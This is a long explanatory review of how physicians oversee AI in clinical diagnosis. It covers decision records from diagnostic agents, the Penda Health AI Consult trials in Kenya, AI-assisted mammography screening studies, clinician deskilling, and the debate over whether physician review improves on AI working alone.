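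### Choosing from a fixed list

Decision2Care, the agent that Bao and colleagues used to test selective review, records its decisions in more detail. It estimates probabilities for two kinds of question: which of several options to choose, and whether a statement is true, for example that a certain test should be ordered now. A separate program carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the probability that it should be ordered is at least 0.5. The agent answers an average of 233 questions per patient, and a typical case takes about two seconds. For every question, the system saves the information available at the time, the probability of each option and the rule it applied.

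One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed her gallbladder. From the history alone, the agent gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89 and a lung clot 0.05. It raised the probability of a clot to 0.45 after an abdominal CT and to 0.96 after a chest CT, which led to the correct diagnosis. A physician reading the first estimates could have seen immediately that the agent was considering a disease of an organ the patient no longer had.

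The list prevents the agent from ordering a test that does not exist. The record also includes options the agent rejected, so it can reveal some omissions. If the agent gave a second troponin test a probability of 0.45, it would not order the test, but a reviewer could see that the test was narrowly rejected. Neither g-AMIE's note nor DxDirector-7B's list of steps shows rejected options.

Human review is still needed, because Decision2Care was confident but wrong in four cases. In one, the patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent settled on that diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the patient's recorded enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, below the 0.70 needed to avoid review, so the case would have gone to a physician.

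Bao and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the record to approve, modify or reject proposed orders, but nobody has tested this. In the replayed admissions, the program acted on its own choices. The closest evidence comes from the three intensive-care clinicians who predicted deaths alongside the agent and also reviewed its 72 predictions, 33 of which were wrong. They rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of their 216 reviews. Even if the other 34 reviews were all of wrong predictions, the clinicians still accepted a wrong prediction in 65 of 99 reviews. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent's output was defensible would therefore have let most of these errors through. This is not a catch rate, because a prediction of death can be reasonable and still turn out wrong.

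### What each design leaves unchecked

| | g-AMIE | DxDirector-7B | Decision2Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part | Takes the history; drafts diagnosis, plan and message | Chooses the steps, interprets results, makes the diagnosis | Chooses tests, diagnosis and treatment from a list |
| Physician's part | Edits and approves before the patient gets advice | Examines and tests on request | Could approve or reject each order |
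| Who played the physician | 20 physicians | GPT-4o | Nobody |
| Left unchecked | Answers to questions the AI did not ask | Choice of tests, interpretation and final diagnosis | Options missing from the list; findings missing from the record |

Suppose the woman's pain began suddenly and goes through to her back, but the AI never asks about either. g-AMIE's overseer reads a coherent note about chest pressure and would have to suspect that something was missing to request another consultation. Under DxDirector-7B, the doctor at the bedside may hear about her back but has no say in the diagnosis. Decision2Care would record a low probability of an aortic tear, and the reviewer would find it consistent with the recorded evidence.

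In all three designs, one person or program meets the patient and another makes or approves the decision. A hospital could instead have the same physician examine the patient and approve treatment and discharge. That physician would have the AI's record open and could add a test. None of these studies tested this arrangement, which would probably use up some of the 40% of physician time that g-AMIE appeared to save.

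## What happened when AI was used on real patients

The largest studies of AI in real clinics cover two arrangements. In Kenya, an AI checks the notes of primary care clinicians, who decide whether to act on its warnings. In European breast screening, an AI score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram.

Some of these studies are randomised trials, which can show whether the AI changed what happened to patients. Others use records of what the AI advised and what clinicians did next. These records can show how often clinicians followed harmful advice, but they seldom show what clinicians would have done without the AI.

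### An AI that reads the notes as clinicians write them

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, so results from these clinics are only indirect evidence about physicians. Since February 2024, the clinics' electronic record has included AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes, without the patient's name, to the language model GPT-4o and returns its advice.

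In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician fills in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to the model. The response takes under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert means a serious concern and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

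Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The developers also had to limit red alerts. A missing vital sign still triggers one, but a history no longer does if it is as full as Penda's clinicians normally take. This makes the alerts tolerable, but the AI is now less likely to flag it if nobody has asked a woman with chest pain whether the pain goes through to her back.

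### How often harmful advice reached the record

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version. Clinicians used it in 47% of their 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the clinician's first notes, the AI's advice and the final record.

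| Finding | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| No change to the notes after the advice | 917 (62%) |
| Actively harmful advice from the AI | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice carried into the final record, fully or partly | 67 |
| Risk in the clinician's notes removed, fully or partly | 118 |

According to the paper's results section, the AI's advice fully removed the risk in 67 of the 118 encounters and partly removed it in the other 51. The abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118.

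Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but a tendency to leave notes unchanged could explain much of the gap. When the researchers re-examined the advice that reviewers had rated as a major safety concern, most cases involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing after such an endorsement could count as having followed harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after good advice counted as having ignored it.

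For the same reason, the 48 encounters (42%) in which clinicians did not act on harmful advice are not a reliable measure of how often clinicians catch AI errors. Some of those clinicians recognised the error, but others may have ignored everything the AI wrote.

Reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Those 1,455 must include at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses, so checking only against guidelines would have missed most of the harmful advice. Some of the AI's mistakes involved local details. It interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged as abnormal an oxygen level that was normal at Nairobi's altitude.

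Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The ratings are uncertain because one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. The study also had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for advice mainly on difficult cases.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the second version during a rollout at 15 clinics. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half, the AI ran but its alerts stayed hidden. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

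After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, cautions that these reductions may be inflated because baseline error rates were unusually high and the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way. The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 49% with it. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22–0.29). Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

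The last colour the AI gave for each part of a visit can be compared with the physicians' ratings.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped identify errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not errors in the choice of tests. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the AI had marked the treatment green. A hospital that sent only red and yellow visits to a physician would miss many errors, including many failures to order a needed test.

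Showing clinicians the alerts also wasn't enough to make them act. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Slow software was part of the reason. Penda then made it faster, appointed a peer coach in each clinic and sent clinicians their own figures, ranked against those of colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Without such efforts, use may decline. In a hospital pilot reported in *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, emergency clinicians used the system less and less over four weeks.

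Two patients died during the Kenyan rollout after the AI produced alerts that their clinicians did not see or may not have seen. One, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician in the group without the tool. The AI produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was not shown them. The other, an infant with low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool. The AI recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

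### No clear change for patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the second version in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

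Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, so a high failure rate there would make the tool look worse in the unadjusted comparison.

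The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study would predict. Even if every treatment failure came from a treatment error, preventing 13% of those errors would prevent only about three failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of ten per 1,000. Their estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

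Other features of the trial may have reduced the difference between the groups. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool recently and would have retained what they learned from it.

The safety results were reassuring but imprecise. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (six deaths and 27 hospital admissions) to the AI. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. With so few events, the odds of either happening in the AI group could have been anywhere from 70% lower than in the control group to nearly twice as high.

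An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 91.8% mostly or definitely safe. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed the alert fully or partly, so a log that counted any change as a resolved alert would be misleading.

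The reviewed alerts come from a randomised trial, but the records have no comparison, so they show how clinicians responded to warnings but not what the same clinicians would have done without them. *From model failure to system harm* draws on both studies by Agweyu and colleagues to argue that hospitals should separately monitor the AI's output, clinicians' use of it and patients' outcomes.

### One radiologist or two

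Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Because most mammograms are normal and breast radiologists are scarce, researchers have tested whether AI can identify which mammograms need a second reader.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists looked at the examination without the marks before seeing them. They had instructions to call women in the highest-risk 1% back for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

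Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,033 women in the trial. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the full trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

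The AI's marks could help radiologists find extra cancers among high-risk images while a lone reader misses some among the rest. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal, are therefore a better test of whether single reading is safe than the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate among nearly 106,000 women as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The result rules out an increase that large but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

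Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. If low AI scores made single readers careless, the effect was too small to cancel this gain. However, MASAI changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it cannot show what would happen if a hospital removed the second reader without giving radiologists the AI's marks.

The score is also much better at identifying cancers that radiologists already find. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study that included the version used in MASAI, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. But Norwegian screening had already missed these cancers, so a second reader might not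 have helped.

All 16 radiologists in the trial worked at the same unit, and most had over five years' experience in breast imaging. Single reading may produce different results in programmes with less experienced readers.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

PRAIM, a larger German study, tested a different use of AI in routine screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It covered 461,818 examinations read by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but displayed an alert only if the radiologist called the examination normal. The alert showed the suspicious location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

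This "safety net" is a form of cognitive forcing. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, but counting the cancers that appear in those women over the next few years would help to show this.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. More than half of this increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never cause illness. The adjustment was needed because the study was not randomised. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group had easier cases. The researchers tested their correction in several ways and got similar results, but only random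 assignment could exclude other differences between the groups.

PRAIM also suggests what human readers add when the AI tags an examination as normal. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had been tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. About 94 healthy women had further tests for each cancer found this way. Removing the human readers would have spared the healthy women those tests but missed the 20 cancers, which were 1.2% of all cancers found in the group.

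The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. They found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 23 per 100,000 in the control group, where both radiologists used ordinary software. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have chosen ordinary software for images that looked less clear. But if the tag did lower the catch rate, attentive radiologists would have found more than 20 cancers in the tagged examinations.

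Other researchers have studied what happens when no radiologist reads the low-risk images. A paired Spanish trial enrolled 31,301 women, according to an abstract on cancer.fr, a French cancer website. The researchers applied both the AI strategy and standard double reading to the same women. Under the AI strategy, the software alone cleared low-risk examinations, and radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read about a third of the examinations. In Norway, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated the effect of such a rule from past examinations of 99,489 women.

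| Study | Examinations without a human reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish trial | About two-thirds | 15% more cancers found, nearly 15% more recalls |
| PRAIM, calculated | 57% | 17% more cancers found, 15% fewer recalls |
| Norway, calculated, scores 1–5 unread | 55% | 2.2% of screen-detected cancers missed |
| Norway, calculated, scores 1–7 unread | 71% | 3.1% of screen-detected cancers missed |

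The Spanish and German increases are relative to double reading without AI. They come from the AI's help with the images that radiologists still read. The Norwegian figures include no such help, so they show only the loss.

In the Spanish trial, standard double reading still protected women whom the AI had wrongly cleared. The trial therefore supports the strategy's accuracy, but does not show how women would fare over several years if the strategy were the only check.

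### Why screening may be a poor guide to a whole diagnosis

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram answers one question from a complete set of images. In a diagnosis with many steps, the AI may also decide what to ask and which tests to order. A second reader of the file cannot supply evidence that the AI never requested. Such missing evidence was the problem in over half of the failures when Wu and colleagues replayed chest-pain visits.

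Many mammograms can also be left to one reader, or none, when AI is used, because cancer is rare. If six in 1,000 women screened have cancer, an AI that wrongly clears 2% of people with the disease would miss about one cancer in every 8,000 women. Acute coronary syndromes are much more common among emergency patients with chest pain. If 15% of those patients had one, an AI with the same miss rate would miss 24 in 8,000. The missed patients could also be harmed within hours, whereas a woman with a slow-growing cancer may still benefit if the next screening round finds it.

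Screening programmes usually have two readers, so they can remove one and still keep a human check. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination. But a clinical officer in Nairobi or an emergency doctor on a night shift often decides alone, so removing their check would leave no human review.

Missed cases are also easier to identify in screening, because cancer registries record interval cancers. Researchers can therefore compare two reading strategies by an outcome that matters to patients. Most individual steps in a diagnosis have no such record, and clinicians often disagree about them, as they did about Chen and colleagues' replayed admissions. Before reducing review of an agent's steps, a hospital would have to decide what counts as a mistake.

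### A physician watching the chat live

The AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues comes closer to a multi-step diagnosis. Physicians watched its 100 chats with real patients and stopped none of them. This is encouraging but does not establish that live supervision is unnecessary, because the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a network the size of Penda's, which receives over 1,000 patients a day, would have about 30 such chats a day.

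The 100 chats also can't be used to estimate what share of errors a supervisor would catch, because the researchers planted none.

Unlike reviewing a transcript afterwards, live supervision lets a physician stop a bad question or false reassurance while the patient is still there. But it saves little physician time, so it is better suited to introducing a system than to routine use. A clinic could begin with live supervision and later watch only a sample of chats, but 100 chats are too few to show when the switch would be safe.

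### Whether clinicians lose or gain skill

All these arrangements rely on clinicians who can recognise a mistake, and regular use of AI could weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. It compares only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

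If the patients were comparable, doctors who had become used to the software missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared two periods and included no centres that never received the software. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a prompt, and that habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning centres to receive the software or not, then testing all the doctors without it several times over the following months.

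Agweyu and colleagues, citing the Polish study, warn that prolonged reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. But the earlier rollout in the same Kenyan clinics suggests that clinicians can also learn from AI. The share of visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Clinicians improved before they received advice on that part of the notes, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes.

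This could be because the colonoscopy software points to a growth while the doctor is still searching, whereas AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician still has to think first. But Penda's clinicians may have learned to write notes that avoid alerts without changing their care. They still had the tool, so the study does not show how they would have worked without it. Penda could find out by hiding the alerts from some of these clinicians for a few weeks and having physicians examine the patients independently.

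## Whether a physician's check improves on the AI alone

Even a skilled physician can make an AI's decisions worse, because an accurate AI makes few errors for the physician to correct and gives many right answers that the physician might wrongly change. Some researchers therefore argue that patients would be safer with less review. Their argument depends on how much better AI is than physicians and on how well the two perform together.

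### Cases that AI diagnosed better than physicians

Microsoft's system MAI-DxO works through a written case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

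The physicians were generalists who worked alone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In an earlier version of the study, they also had no references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks and colleagues are core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. Allowing references narrowed the gap from 61 percentage points to 47, so the lack of references explains only part of it. The study still did not include specialist teams, to whom a generalist would normally refer such a hard case.

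Suppose one of these physicians checked MAI-DxO's answers to 100 of the difficult cases. About 17 of the answers would be wrong. Correcting a third of those would add about six right diagnoses, but wrongly changing 7% of the other 83 answers would cancel that gain.

MIRA, an agent built on the older model GPT-4o, handled whole emergency visits in a simulated record system. It could question a simulated patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and admit the patient. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports that the simulation used 500 real cases covering eight conditions. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians.

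MIRA was compared with only four physicians. As Topol points out, the cases were also unusually clean and complete, and MIRA received everything as text. Its treatment decisions were weaker than its diagnoses. It correctly ordered procedures such as appendix removal 53.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. Of the 468 drugs it ordered, 99.8% were safe and suited to the patient's condition, but that figure does not account for drugs it should have ordered but didn't. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) presents MIRA as a possible partner for physicians and calls for studies on real patients.

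A Harvard study used real emergency records that the researchers had not cleaned up. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that the researchers did not conclude that hospitals could remove physicians from diagnosis.

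### Deciding which patients at home need help

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested AI on the narrower decision of how urgently to respond when patients with chronic diseases measure their blood pressure, oxygen level or weight at home. Their agent, Sentinel, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look through the patient's record, then classifies the reading as an emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), something to monitor, or not an issue.

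Three physicians and three nurse practitioners classified the same 500 past readings, with three of the six clinicians assigned to each reading. They had unlimited time but worked from a prepared summary, whereas Sentinel chose what to open. Sentinel looked up the patient's medicines every time, but Kim and colleagues do not mention a medicines list among the materials the clinicians saw.

The researchers compared each clinician with Sentinel by judging both against the other two clinicians who had rated the same reading. They dropped readings on which those two disagreed. Sentinel recognised 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%), and the clinicians recognised 24 (60.0%). The same reading could count up to three times, so there were fewer than 40 separate emergencies. One nurse practitioner also lowered the clinicians' figure by recognising only one of eight emergencies. The other five clinicians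 together recognised 72%.

That nurse practitioner flagged 20 of the 21 readings that needed a response within a day (95.2%), so the mistake must have been to label emergencies as merely urgent. The abstract states that Sentinel beat every clinician on this broader measure too, but Sentinel's figure was 90.9%, slightly lower than the nurse practitioner's.

The patients' outcomes are unknown, so the study used agreement between clinicians as its standard, although any two of them chose the same category for only 59.7% of readings. Of Sentinel's 56 emergency alerts, 33 were too high when compared with the majority rating of the three clinicians. Two more physicians re-examined the 17 most extreme escalations and judged 11 justified and six debatable, but they could read Sentinel's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. Kim and colleagues describe no similar re-examination of the 38 readings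 that Sentinel rated as less serious than the majority did. They are all affiliated with AnsibleHealth, the company whose patients they studied.

The study did not test a clinician and Sentinel together, but its figures can illustrate why it matters what a reviewer is allowed to do. The table assumes that Sentinel does not influence the clinician's judgment of each reading, and that the clinician's errors are unrelated to Sentinel's.

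| An emergency alert goes out if | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|
| Sentinel raises it | 97.5% |
| The clinician raises it | 60.0% |
| Both agree | 58.5% |
| Either one raises it | 99.0% |

A clinician who could cancel alerts would eliminate Sentinel's advantage, while one who could only add alerts would slightly increase it. But every false alarm from either the clinician or Sentinel would then go out, and Sentinel alone already produced 52 false alarms among 144 emergency or urgent alerts, by the clinicians' standard. A hospital could limit the damage from wrongly canceled alerts by letting nurses downgrade urgent alerts but not emergencies.

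### The argument that physicians will hold AI back

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. They also expect that once AI is consistently better than physicians, human corrections will probably make its results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay and notes that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

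Most of their evidence comes from simulations, but one trial they cite involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. The AI may have been faster because it could adjust the dose more often, rather than because it chose better doses. In that case, the trial mainly shows how much waiting for a physician delays reaching the best dose.

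The essay bases its claim that a human check makes AI worse on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but significantly lowered performance below that of the AI alone when the AI was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

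Removing the physician's check protects patients if the check makes decisions worse. If it makes no difference on average, removing it only saves time, and a hospital might keep the check in case the AI breaks down. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, people did worse than a reliable AI but better than a failing one.

The result also depends on how the human and the AI share the work. When Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, the combination did better than either alone. An arrangement could therefore work well for a particular step even if the average over many experiments is unfavorable.

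Emanuel and his co-authors blame the poor results on algorithm aversion and on the loss of skill that may follow from relying on AI. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. It is the opposite of automation bias, but both make a physician's check less useful.

They also suggest that medicine may follow the same course as chess, where human–computer teams once did well but computers alone had surpassed the best teams by 2017. The comparison is weak because a physician who has examined the patient may know something the AI does not, whereas a chess player and a computer see the same board.

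### What physicians left out of AI's plans

The first trials of physicians working with language models tested whether the AI helped the physician, not whether a physician's check improved on the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) mentions trial evidence that access to a model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning in the settings tested. The best-known result of this kind comes from Goh and colleagues (2024), who used a model now several generations old.

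In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that advice could cause. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 possible actions in response. At least three physicians rated whether taking or omitting each action could harm the patient, and how badly.

Following the advice of the AI systems tested risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

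An updated version of the paper adds a randomised trial from April 2026. In it, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The score combines precision (P), the share of the plan's actions that experts considered appropriate, with recall (R), the share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

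score = 2PR / (P + R)

Both shares give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. A severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Suppose a patient needs seven actions, and omitting them could do severe harm for one, moderate harm for two, and mild harm for four. The weights add up to 44 (24 + 16 + 4). A plan that includes only the first action has a recall of 55%, which is higher than the 45% for a plan that includes the other six.

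Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with ordinary references, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never opened the chat. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. This could be algorithm aversion, but busy doctors may also ask one short question and take only the answer they were looking for.

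Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the AI missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would, by calculation, have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4's replies to the physicians' brief questions. With full instructions to write a complete plan, the AI alone might have done as well as the combination.

Even so, it suggests a better form of review than asking a physician to accept or reject a plan. The AI could write the plan, and the physician could add whatever is missing but would have to give a reason for every deletion. The trial does not show how many severe errors such a check would remove, because nobody in it worked this way and its main outcome was the combined score, not the number of severe errors.

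The scoring may have been unfair to the physicians. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the plan only implied it, and physicians tend to write briefly. Topol gives an example from a test of Google's AMIE in which a physician recommended an antibiotic without further detail, while the AI specified the drug, the dose and the number of days. A pharmacist needs those details, but a physician who leaves them out of a test answer may still know them.

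Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also had AI models review one another. This did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. A weak reviewer, human or AI, can therefore make good work worse. Review by another company's model was 2.6 percentage points better than self-review, presumably because different models make different mistakes.

### Rare errors and findings at the bedside

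One argument against reducing review is that average accuracy can hide rare but severe errors. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a fifth of its errors are severe, it exposes 2% of patients to severe harm. A physician who is wrong in 20% of cases, but whose errors are severe only one time in 20, is less accurate overall yet exposes only 1% of patients to severe harm.

The NOHARM trial suggests that real AI errors don't follow this pattern, but the question is still open. The trial's score weighted severe errors far more heavily, and many AI systems still outscored the physicians. But most of the cases were low-urgency outpatient problems, so the result could be different for emergency patients with chest pain.

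Toma and Yusupov object more generally that when a model is right about 95% of patients with a disease, the clinician cannot tell from the model whether the next patient is among the other 5%. This is equally true of a physician with the same record, so it does not show that the physician should have the last word. Toma and Yusupov also suggest, more usefully, that separate software could flag patients who differ markedly from those in the AI's training data, and that a physician could review those patients first.

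Defenders of physician review can also point out that the simulations leave out what a doctor learns at the bedside. MAI-DxO, MIRA and the NOHARM systems all worked from text. The physicians in the comparison could not see that the 58-year-old woman was pale and sweating either, so they lost an advantage they have at work. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

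This objection supports having a physician examine the patient much more than it supports having one approve a file from another room. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients, according to EconoTimes. If those physicians catch conditions that MAI-DxO misses, the researchers could check whether the decisive clue came from the examination.

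### Choosing a risk for a particular patient

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. In a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they argue that treatment is a different kind of decision because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their argument.

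For example, guidelines may recommend a strong anti-clotting drug after a heart attack. A frail patient who has already had a serious bleed might reasonably accept a higher risk of another heart attack to reduce the risk of bleeding again. A test that scores plans against guidelines could count that choice as an error. Topol has the same worry about MIRA and AMIE, and does not consider their close agreement with guidelines entirely good.

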